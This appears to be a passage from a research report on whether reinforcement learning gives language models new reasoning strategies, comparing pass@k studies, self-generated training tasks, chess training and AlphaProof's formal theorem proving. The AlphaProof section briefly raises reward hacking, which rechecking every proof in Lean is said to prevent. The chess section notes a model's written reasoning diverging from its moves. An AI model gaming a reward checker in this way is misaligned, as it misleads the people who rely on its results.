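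*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) measured progress by reasoning depth instead of test scores, tracking how much training models needed to solve logic problems with longer chains of reasoning. The training needed grew as a power of the depth, with an exponent from 1.05 for the simplest logic to 2.60 for the richest, so doubling the depth took between 2 and 6 times as much training. That is a large increase, but much smaller than under exponential growth, in which every extra step of reasoning would multiply the training needed. The order of the training problems also mattered. In one setting, the exponent was 1.33 with a curriculum and 2.36 with training only on difficult problems. At those rates, ten times the compute lets a model reach 5.6 times the depth with a curriculum and 2.7 times the depth without one.

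### RL's share in released models

Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. They say OpenAI kept up with its competitors for 18 months through RL and other training after pretraining. This claim is the most striking evidence for RL from released models.

If they are right, RL can improve models a great deal. But the claim comes from industry analysts, not from OpenAI, and a shared starting point doesn't isolate the effect of RL compute, because other things changed over the same period. OpenAI bought large amounts of expert-written data and new environments, and it fed data from earlier training programmes back into later models. The newer models could also write longer answers. By Ord's reading, when answers were the same length, each generation improved performance only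 about as much as tripling the number of tokens would.

Public estimates of RL's share of training compute vary widely. The highest is for Composer 1.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied and a weak source, reports Cursor's disclosure that RL used more compute than pretraining the base model.

| Model | RL compute compared with pretraining | Source |
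|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch | Probably under 5%, for all post-training | Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen, early 2026 | About 5%, for all post-training | Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 | About equal | xAI's chart, as read by Ord |
| Composer 1.5 | More than 100% | Digital Applied |

The shares also depend on whether compute is measured in operations or chip time. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL. At the midpoints, an operation takes twice as much chip time in RL, so a developer that used equal numbers of operations for the two would spend about two-thirds of its chip time on RL.

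The amount of RL compute is uncertain even in the best-documented case. R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's R1 trained by RL alone after pretraining, used 100,000 chip-hours. At Epoch AI's assumed speeds, that is between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² operations. The founders of Mechanize put R1's RL stage at 6 × 10²³, which is more than those chips could have done in that time at full speed. R1 had further RL stages, but they probably don't explain so large a difference. If the lower estimate is right, developers had even more room to increase RL compute cheaply than Mechanize thought.

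Most of these estimates are for models released in 2025. If the leading laboratories have since reached the share of compute that Grok 4 used for reinforcement learning, they would have already made the increases in Ord's table that add little to total training compute. Companies still at 5% could increase their reinforcement learning compute tenfold while raising total training compute by less than half.

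### How AlphaZero's curve differs

The Go programs kept getting stronger with more training, but their progress slowed too. After 13 days of training on Go, AlphaZero had only a modest lead over the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. By then, both programs were far stronger than any human. For a language model, whether progress slows matters less than how the level it eventually reaches compares with the best human.

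If a model's performance follows an S-curve that levels off below the best specialists, more RL of the same kind won't produce a leap. The developer would have to raise that limit with a larger model, longer answers or new problems. If the curve levels off above the best specialists, the model will pass them as it improves, possibly with no visible jump.

A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis means that each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. The sharpest break from earlier progress then comes while RL is still a small share of training compute, because a developer can increase it tenfold within months. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another sudden break would probably require a better training method as well as more compute. How performance is measured also matters. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that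 researchers studying game-playing agents found that scores rose too unevenly to predict, so they measured skill by the least compute needed to reach the same score.

The supply of problems may explain much of the difference between the two kinds of curve. Khatri and colleagues trained their models repeatedly on about 52,000 problems and dropped those that the model had come to solve at least 90% of the time, so it had less to learn from as it improved. AlphaZero played new games against an opponent that improved along with it. A ceiling measured on a fixed set of problems may therefore partly reflect the limits of that set. A long training run with a steady supply of harder problems that people don't have to write would test this explanation.

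## Does reinforcement learning give language models strategies they did not already have?

Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem once in fifty attempts, and nine times in ten after reinforcement learning (RL). The model already had the method, and RL made it more reliable. If that is all RL does, more compute will produce a model that does every time what it could already do occasionally, and its best ideas will still come from the human text it read in pretraining. RL would then never lead a language model to an equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37. Forecasts of a leap depend on RL adding methods that the pretrained model lacked, and researchers have been testing since early 2025 whether it does.

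### What R1-Zero started with

DeepSeek-R1-Zero made many people think RL could give language models new strategies. DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a pretrained model, skipping the usual stage of training on worked solutions. The model still came to write long chains of thought. In one passage DeepSeek published, the model stops partway through a problem, writes "Wait", and re-evaluates its approach.

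Despite a name that recalls AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a network already trained on a vast amount of human text, including textbooks, solved exercises and online discussions in which people catch their own mistakes. People also supplied the training problems and their answers. The only human input left out was a set of demonstrations at one late stage of training.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (July 2026) repeated the approach in *Ring-Zero* with a trillion-parameter model that has about 63 billion parameters active at a time. The model made 16 attempts at each mathematics problem and earned one point for a correct answer and one for the required format. The team limited each attempt to 4,000 tokens at first and doubled the limit every 800 training steps until it reached 64,000.

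After this first stage the model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME competition, where R1-Zero had scored 77.9%. The team then collected the model's own shortest correct solutions, trimmed them, trained the original pretrained model on them, and resumed RL. This raised the score on the 2026 competition from 84.2% to 92.5%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest models in the comparison, scored just over 98%. Worked human solutions are therefore not necessary for very good competition mathematics, but going without them did not make this model better than the strongest ones.

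The model's writing suggests that much of its reasoning came from pretraining. It uses "brain fart" for a mistake, "wing it" when a calculation gets tedious, and "nailed it" for a success. Nobody rewarded these phrases, and Tang and colleagues suspect that they come from internet forums in the pretraining text. The model also began to number its steps and check its own work without being rewarded for either. A version with about a tenth as many parameters did so only with a specially designed reward.

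### The pass@k test

Researchers test whether RL has added anything by giving an RL-trained model and its pretrained version many attempts at each problem. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The pretrained model solves problem A on 40% of attempts and problem B on 1%. After RL, it solves A on 90% of attempts but B on only 0.1%.

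| Average over the two problems | One attempt | 10 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 20.5% | 54.5% | 96.2% |
| After RL | 45.1% | 50.5% | 61.3% |

An ordinary benchmark gives a model one attempt per problem, and by that measure RL more than doubled the score. With 256 attempts, the pretrained model almost always solves problem B, while the RL-trained model usually does not. If RL had taught the model a method for a problem it could not solve before, the trained model would stay ahead no matter how many attempts each model got.

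In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* on several families of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning with diagrams. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the pretrained models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then went ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Two other trained models started nearly 30% ahead on the 2024 AIME, and their pretrained versions also overtook them.

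Over a single training run, the model's accuracy with one attempt at each training problem rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell.

A model that gets 256 tries at a numerical answer may hit the right number by accident. To check whether this explained the results, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The pretrained model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning in at least one attempt. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because the code has to pass every test.

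Another possible explanation is that RL makes a model's answers more alike, so repeated attempts help less. The team made the trained model's choices more random, to match the variety of the pretrained model's output. This helped slightly, but the pretrained model still did better at large k.

The test can also detect new abilities. Yue and colleagues ran it on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and this model clearly beat its pretrained version at every k. Training on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems the small model could solve, which RL on its own attempts did not do.

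The team also reported that the pretrained model assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, which suggests it might have been able to write them itself. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only two problems.

### Would Move 37 have passed?

AlphaGo's imitation network, which had learned from human players, gave Move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 moves had been sampled from that network, there would have been a 63% chance of getting Move 37 at least once. By the logic of pass@k, the network could already produce the move. AlphaGo added the judgement that it was better than the obvious moves. A language model would do something very similar if it learned to prefer a brilliant argument that its pretrained version produced once in 10,000 attempts, and that would be more than a gain in reliability.

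The pass@k results don't rule out a Move 37 as clearly as they seem to. They measure whether RL extends the set of problems a model can solve in a practical number of attempts, and RL could extend that set without teaching any new steps. Suppose a problem requires five unusual steps, and the pretrained model takes each of them 1% of the time. It will take all five about once in 10 billion attempts, so no practical pass@k test would find the solution. Now suppose RL on easier problems, each requiring only one of those steps, raises each rate to 50%. The model will then solve the hard problem about 3% of the time, and the solution will be new in practice even though the pretrained model could already take every step.

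This is probably the optimists' best mechanism. If it were at work, the trained model would stay ahead at large k on hard problems in the test. Yue and colleagues didn't see that, but their training runs were fairly short, and they left open whether much more training would change the result.

### Longer training and wider sampling

NVIDIA's ProRL, published the month after Yue's study, is the best-known reply. It ran RL for thousands of steps on a varied mixture of tasks and reported that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve. But *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA paper by an overlapping team, reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. Another 134 hours of the same training raised its mathematics score only from 61.7 to 62.0, and its score on logic puzzles began to fall after a small early gain.

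Their explanation also accounts for the shrinking range that Yue and colleagues found. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of successful attempts can lower the probability of approaches that happened not to come up. A correct approach with a 1% probability is missing from 85% of batches of 16 attempts, and the update may then make it even rarer. It is missing from only 0.6% of batches of 512. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, large batches kept every correct token from losing probability.

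Liu and colleagues then restarted the stalled model with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16. After 174 hours on 64 chips, about 11,000 chip-hours, the mathematics score had risen to 63.0, the programming score from 52.0 to 54.2 and the puzzle score from 61.3 to 63.1. They conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration, not from a limit of RL itself.

The gains are steady but small. With equal compute, the two methods differed by a third of a percentage point over more than 10,000 test results. The scores also come from single attempts. Liu and colleagues show that pass@k must rise if the chance of success rises on every problem, but the average score can rise while the chance of success falls on some problems, as in the two-problem example. Their results therefore show that a stalled model can improve, but not that it can solve problems that were out of reach before.

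### New evidence in 2026

The results of several later experiments on single answers are consistent with those of Yue and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from RL, reports that RL raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family by 2.1 points at one attempt but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% at 64 attempts.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applied the test to factual recall. After RL, models matched in one or two attempts what had taken 16 or 32 before, and the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. This is to be expected, because nobody can work out a person's birthplace by reasoning. If RL helps a model state it, the information must already have been in the weights.

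In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RLVR did not extend the range of problems models could solve, but that training with a curriculum could. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary RLVR lowered the average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 0.5 points. They attribute this to RLVR needing at least one success to learn from a problem, so a model learns nothing from the problems it never solves, which are the ones that would extend its range.

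Their remedy first gives the student model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorts the problems by how soon it first succeeds. A stronger model then writes solutions to 20 problems near the edge of the student's ability, 10 that the student solves only after many attempts and 10 that it has just failed to solve. The student trains on these solutions and returns to RL on problems of suitable difficulty. The cycle runs three times. The average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the pretrained models.

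With surprisingly little outside help, these models learned methods for harder problems that they had not found by trial and error. This is much more encouraging for a laboratory that wants to improve a small model than for the forecast of an AlphaZero-style leap, because the new ideas came from a teacher, which the strongest model in the world does not have.

The results differ for agents that act over many turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models on a grid puzzle, multi-turn programming and computer terminal tasks. With each of three RL algorithms, the trained models stayed ahead of their pretrained versions as the number of attempts grew. In *KARL* (2026), an agent trained for knowledge work solved more problems in two attempts than the original model, GLM 4.5 Air, did in sixteen. It could also solve some training tasks that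 the original had failed in all sixteen attempts.

Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that a model can't do something. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt has a 72% chance of failing all sixteen. Still, the trained agents' lead is much larger than any that RLVR has shown on mathematics with a similar number of attempts, and it may well be real. Pretraining text contains many solved equations but few step-by-step records of somebody operating software and reacting to what it returns, so the model has more left to learn from RL. Some of what it learns may be new to the model but unsurprising to a human expert, such as issuing commands in the right form or not giving up after an error message.

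Ring-Zero's much larger model showed both patterns in turn. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its single-attempt accuracy kept climbing until the end. Tang and colleagues describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening, and argue that the discoveries were abilities that pretraining had left dormant. The early rise may also have come from the model learning to finish its answers in the required format and from the team raising the limit on answer length, which by itself makes longer solutions possible.

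They also call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" that RL can't exceed. The plateau they observed is consistent with that claim, but they did not test it directly. They trained on mathematics for which pretraining had already supplied most of the relevant techniques. A plateau can also mean that the training problems had become too easy, and they themselves recommend using problems that get harder as the model improves.

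### Models that set their own problems

AlphaZero never ran out of suitable problems because its opponent improved along with it. *Absolute Zero* (2025) tried to give a language model the same advantage. A single pretrained model invents programming tasks and solves them, and running the code establishes the right answers.

Every task involves a program, an input and an output, with one of them hidden. Suppose the model writes a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, and proposes the input [3, 1, 3]. Running the program gives [1, 3]. The model can then practise in three ways:

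- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. [1, 3] itself would do, and the computer checks this by running the program.
- Induction: given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

The computer rejects proposals that don't run, might do damage, or give different results each time. As proposer, the model gets the most reward for tasks it solves only some of the time as solver, and none for tasks it always or never solves. This keeps the difficulty matched to the model's ability, as self-play does, without anyone having to supply new problems.

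Models trained with this method reportedly improved at mathematics too, although they had practised only on code. But "zero data" needs the same qualification as "R1-Zero", because the model that proposed the tasks had already learned to program from human code.

AlphaZero's practice also stayed relevant because anything that made its opponent harder to beat was by definition better Go. A programming task, however, can be hard without being worth learning from. A program that shuffles forty numbers through twenty meaningless steps will make the solver fail often enough to earn the proposer a reward, but it teaches little beyond keeping careful track of values. The proposer gets no signal about whether a task is useful, and it can only invent tasks from ideas it already has.

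Outside code, a model that invents its own problems often can't check the answers. No program can run a mathematics problem written in ordinary language to find its answer. R-Zero, a later system in which one copy of a model writes problems for another, uses the solver's most common answer as the answer key. Its scores rose over the first rounds, but the key became less accurate as the problems got harder. If the solver reaches the right answer in 30% of attempts and makes the same mistake in 40%, the key contains the mistake, and RL then trains the model to make it more often. The method is therefore least reliable on problems beyond the model's current ability, which are the ones it would have to learn to solve to make a leap.

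### "Aha" moments

When R1-Zero wrote "Wait" and changed course in the middle of a solution, many readers thought that RL had taught the model to have insights. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) looked for such moments in more than a million chains of thought. They trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with RL and saved copies during training. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to free one of them. GPT-4o marked each place where a model abandoned one approach for another, and its labels agreed well with those of human judges.

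Such changes of approach appeared in 6.3% of the chains, and became neither more common nor more useful during training. For the smallest model, 2.6% of the answers with a change of approach were right, against 16.4% of those without one. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because changes were most frequent in Rush Hour, where the model almost never succeeded. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14% and 33%. Models also change approach more often on hard problems, but even among attempts at the same problem, those with a change of approach were about 8 percentage points less likely to succeed.

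When the smallest model was told, in a sentence added after its answer, to reconsider and answer again, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Twice as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so reconsidering was useful, but the model seldom did it effectively on its own.

The study's conclusions are limited because its models learned little in training. The smallest model improved by only 4 points in mathematics and stayed near zero on Rush Hour, so it may never have reached the stage where R1-Zero's behaviour appears. The method also detects only changes that show up in a model's text. But the study does undermine the popular view that the word "Wait" in a chain of thought signals a new idea. Pretraining text contains the word in the same kind of place, so it is weak evidence that an idea is new, or even good.

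### Training a language model to play chess

Chess allows a direct comparison with AlphaZero, and language models have been surprisingly bad at it. In an exhibition tournament in August 2025, leading reasoning models still made illegal moves and simple blunders. In *Reasoning Through Chess*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter model and trained it on about 120 million tokens of chess material, much of it from a chess engine. They then applied RL to four tasks: playing a move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing a piece's legal moves. When the model played a move, its reward depended on the engine's ranking of that move, with 1 for the best legal move and 0 for the worst.

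RL clearly improved the model's play. On 400 test positions, the model chose the best move more often and poor moves less often. It also made fewer false statements about the board, although the training did not reward this. On several tasks it beat gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with many times more parameters. In complete games it did badly against OpenAI's o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect the cause was poor opening play, because they had trained the model mostly on positions from the middle and end of games.

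In one version of the experiment, the model first learned to name the best move straight away. RL then improved its moves but made its explanations worse, and it often played good moves that had little to do with the reasoning it wrote. A version that had learned from sequences of four to six moves kept its reasoning consistent with its moves. A model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what RL has taught it, which is another reason to be careful with "aha" moments.

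The model never approached superhuman play, and the design made a Move 37 almost impossible. The reward was based on the engine's evaluation of each move, so the model could at best learn to agree with the engine, and a move better than the engine's choice would have earned less. AlphaZero learned from the results of games against itself, so no existing program's evaluations limited it. The study shows that RL can make a language model much better at a game it plays poorly, but an AlphaZero-style test would need full games, self-play and a reward for winning.

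### From small models to frontier models

Apart from Ring-Zero, most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and ran for hundreds or a few thousand steps. Ring-Zero provides direct evidence that size matters. Under the same training, its trillion-parameter model reached 89% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while its 104-billion-parameter model reached only 72% after 5,200. The smaller model then scored 86% when it learned from written solutions instead of RL, so it could evidently learn the methods but had not found them by itself. Larger models seem to discover more through trial and error, so results from small ones probably understate what RL can find in frontier models.

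Other results from the small studies should carry over better to larger models. A model of any size learns nothing from a problem that it fails on every attempt, and training on small batches of attempts can eliminate rare approaches. But the small studies can't show where the limit lies for a model that starts with far more knowledge, trains in thousands of environments and uses tools. Outsiders can't measure it either, because the pass@k test needs the model from both before and after reinforcement learning, and the leading laboratories seldom release the pretrained version. Systems such as AlphaProof also add a search during training that none of the models in the small studies had.

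Even a clear win for RL at large k would show less than forecasters claim. The test problems have known answers, and usually known methods. If a trained model solves a problem that its pretrained version never could, it has gained a strategy that is new to the model, but none of these studies had specialists judge whether any solution was new to them.

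## Did the method carry over to formal mathematics?

AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, is the closest known transfer of AlphaZero's method to reasoning, with both AlphaZero's search and an exact simulator. The method did carry over, since AlphaProof learned a great deal from its own attempts. But it did not surpass the best human contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and general language models writing ordinary prose scored higher at the 2025 Olympiad than AlphaProof had.

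### Theorem proving as a single-player game

A formal proof is written in a programming language strict enough for a computer to check every step. AlphaProof uses one called Lean, which shows the goals that remain and the facts available for reaching them. The user types a tactic, a short command that advances the proof by one logical step, and Lean either rejects it or shows the updated goals and facts. When no goals remain, Lean verifies the whole proof.

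Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat formal proof as a game. The state is what Lean displays, an action is a tactic, and each tactic loses one point, which favours short proofs. As in Go, the computer can return to any earlier position. Because there is no opponent, AlphaProof never has to commit to a move, and it grows a single search tree until it finds a proof or runs out of budget.

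To show that some prime number is larger than n, AlphaProof might define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. It then has to show that p is prime and that p is larger than n. If the first goal takes one more tactic and the second takes four, the position counts as four steps from the end, because the score depends only on the longest branch. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to encourage AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

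AlphaProof's design also allows the repeat visits that tree search needs, which ordinary language rarely permits. Its network proposes a limited number of tactics in each position. The program discards those that Lean rejects, merges those that lead to the same position, and returns many times to the promising ones. There is little opportunity for reward hacking because the team checks every finished proof again with the standard Lean program. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what the mathematician meant.

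### Eighty million statements from a million problems

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It produces a policy (a list of likely tactics) and a value (an estimate of the number of steps left), as AlphaZero's does, but it started with human data. It first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from the human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

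Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a theorem prover needs many different statements to prove, and few existed in Lean. The team therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, including several versions of each problem. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60% of the time, but only 33% of the time in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements. The errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated statement can still be proved or disproved. Producing the statements took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's chips working for a day), compared with 80,000 for the main RL stage.

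During that stage, a scheduler favoured statements that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. It randomly set each one as something to prove or disprove, and allowed more search after failures. The network then trained on the steps of the proofs and disproofs that the search found, mixed with 10% human steps. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof learned nothing from failed attempts. But it largely avoided the credit problem in RLVR, because a finished proof leaves out the search's dead ends.

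Silver and Sutton give rounder figures, about a hundred thousand human proofs at the start and a hundred million more that AlphaProof generated. These differ from the counts in Hubert and colleagues because the 300,000 human examples there are single steps and the 80 million are statements, which AlphaProof could attempt more than once. Silver and Sutton's figures leave out the pretraining text and the million problems that people wrote. Silver told the New York Times in 2024 that this type of AI "learns by itself and can scale indefinitely" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *From Google DeepMind (it's happening)*, 2024), but "learns by itself" is true only of the proofs.

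### What training and search each added

Pretrained language models often catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get enough attempts, but AlphaProof's results look different. Its final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations per problem, and earlier networks from the same training run could not match this even with vastly more search. Although tree search differs from making independent attempts, this is good evidence that RL extended the range of problems the system could solve in practice.

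For each of the hardest problems, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and a copy of AlphaProof trains further on them until it can prove the original. Rute (2024) reported on a forum for Lean users that Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind gave examples such as first proving a statement only for even numbers, or only for numbers below some limit.

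Hubert and colleagues tested the system on 258 past Olympiad problems, none of them geometry, and 189 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The table shows the percentage it solved.

| Average compute per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

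AlphaProof kept improving with more compute, but a thousandfold increase, from 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days per problem, added only about 15 points on the Olympiad problems. Running all 258 problems at 500 TPU-days each would take about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the whole main RL stage. Even with the larger budget, AlphaProof solved only 20% of the combinatorics problems, against more than 70% in algebra and number theory.

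### The 2024 Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school pupils attempt six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the problems came out, and experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini suggested 500 candidate answers for each and AlphaProof tried to rule out the wrong ones. Within ten minutes per candidate, it disproved 99% of the candidates for the first problem but only 7% for the sixth, the hardest of the competition.

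AlphaProof proved two algebra problems and one in number theory, each after two to three days of training on variants. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave every solution full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

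Krywko (2025), in *DeepMind's latest*, points out that AlphaProof alone earned 21 points, a bronze-medal score, and would have run out of time under human rules.

Lean is an exact simulator, but only for problems that people have managed to express in it. One of the combinatorics problems asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid of hidden monsters. About a third of the contestants solved it, but the experts failed to express it in Lean on the first day. Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo* explains that people find the idea of a strategy natural, but Lean needs a definition of it as a function from everything the snail has learned to its next path. Olympiad geometry was also hard to express, because Mathlib lacked some of the concepts needed to state the problems.

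### Were the proofs new in kind?

Silver and Sutton write that AlphaProof proves theorems "in a manner quite different to human mathematicians". In DeepMind's announcement, Gowers said it was very impressive that the program could find a "non-obvious construction". A review of the proofs on Lemmata, a blog on AI and mathematics, was less favorable.

The sixth problem, which only five contestants solved, concerns functions that satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of numbers. It asks for the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take, and the answer is 2. Human solvers first prove general properties of f, such as that different inputs always give different outputs, and build on them. AlphaProof seems to have proved nothing general about f. It applied the equations repeatedly and worked through a very long list of cases. Lemmata had seen no human solution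 like it, and thought no mathematician would want to work with it. The scoring rule may have encouraged this style, since a proof that splits into dozens of short cases is penalized only for its deepest one.

Solving the number theory problem depends on looking at remainders after division by ab + 1. AlphaProof found this idea, and its proof closely matches one of the official solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had failed on the problem, wrote a valid proof after Lemmata gave it the idea as a hint.

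This is one blogger's reading of a few proofs, but it suggests that a proof can differ from human ones without offering a new idea. Move 37 surprised professional Go players and then changed how they played. The proof of the sixth problem was unlike human ones because it was long and unilluminating, and there is no sign that mathematicians learned a technique from it.

### Gold medals in prose

At the 2025 IMO, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked within the human time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems into Lean. Some later systems learned to write such proofs without an exact checker. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes reinforcement learning in which a model trained to judge written proofs takes the place of Lean. The Chinese company reports that its M3 model then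 passed the gold threshold on the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

Meanwhile, other developers built formal provers. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) counts Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in a wave of open provers that sometimes replace explicit search with the model's own reasoning. Kimina-Prover mixes natural-language reasoning with pieces of Lean code, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). Both provers were far behind AlphaProof at first, with scores of 1.6% and 5.3% on the Putnam problems in the table above, according to Hubert and colleagues.

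The gap closed quickly. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to call tools while it works, solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, and that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold level on the 2025 IMO. It kept AlphaZero-style tree search but added a separate stage of informal reasoning. Another system, Gauss, wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify existing proofs about sphere packing that had won a Fields Medal, in one case from a detailed plan that people had prepared.

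Skill at writing proofs in ordinary language doesn't automatically carry over to Lean, and for a general model, working in Lean can be harder than the mathematics. *LEAP* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60 Olympiad-style problems that experts had translated into Lean by hand. With 128 attempts per problem, the model proved 20% of the easier set and 3.3% of the harder set, far below its results in ordinary language.

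### Is an exact checker necessary?

For gold-medal mathematics, a formal proof checker is evidently not necessary. It isn't sufficient for a leap either, since AlphaProof had an exact simulator, search and a value estimate, and still fell short of the best pupils. Its small network and the scarcity of mathematics in Lean may explain part of this. General models have read far more mathematics, and research-level results in 2026 have also come largely from general-purpose models, according to Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*

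The case for a formal checker gets stronger as the problems get harder. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, a mathematician reports that chatbots were usually right on standard topics but subtly wrong at the cutting edge. Every model she asked made the same false assumption about a class of infinite-dimensional categories. A learned verifier with similar training could easily share that mistake and reward proofs that contain it, whereas Lean would reject them. Experts can catch such errors in competition problems, but nobody could correct a system that had surpassed the experts.

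### AlphaProof and the weak form of the leap

The weak form requires only one domain, so breadth doesn't matter here. AlphaProof does as follows on the other five criteria.

| Criterion | AlphaProof | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Above the best humans | No | Bronze-level score alone, with days of computing |
| New strategies that experts accept | No | An unusual proof, but no sign of adoption |
| Gains from its own experience | Yes | Large gains on unseen problems during RL |
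| Break from earlier progress | Yes, in formal proving | Earlier systems solved only a few of the easiest Olympiad problems |
| Gains without new human data | Partly | It generated its own proofs, but people wrote the original problems |

AlphaProof therefore resembles AlphaStar more than AlphaZero. The newer provers come closer to AlphaZero in performance, since very few students have ever solved all 12 Putnam problems in the exam's six hours. But the Putnam is an undergraduate exam, and its setters already have a solution to every problem.

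## Do the results of 2025 and 2026 amount to such a leap?

Between May and November 2026, general language models moved past competition problems and proved statements that no mathematician had proved, ending with the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The models probably now meet the first criterion for an AlphaZero-style leap in mathematics, which is performance above the best humans. The other criteria are harder to judge, especially whether the gains came from reinforcement learning.

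### From benchmarks to open problems

Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The set changed because a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but this makes little difference to the comparison. Even if 42% of the original tier was impossible to get right, the early model would have solved only about 9% of the sound problems.

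Every FrontierMath problem has an answer that its author already knows. Probably no single mathematician could get a near-perfect score, because the problems come from many specialities, but a well-chosen team might.

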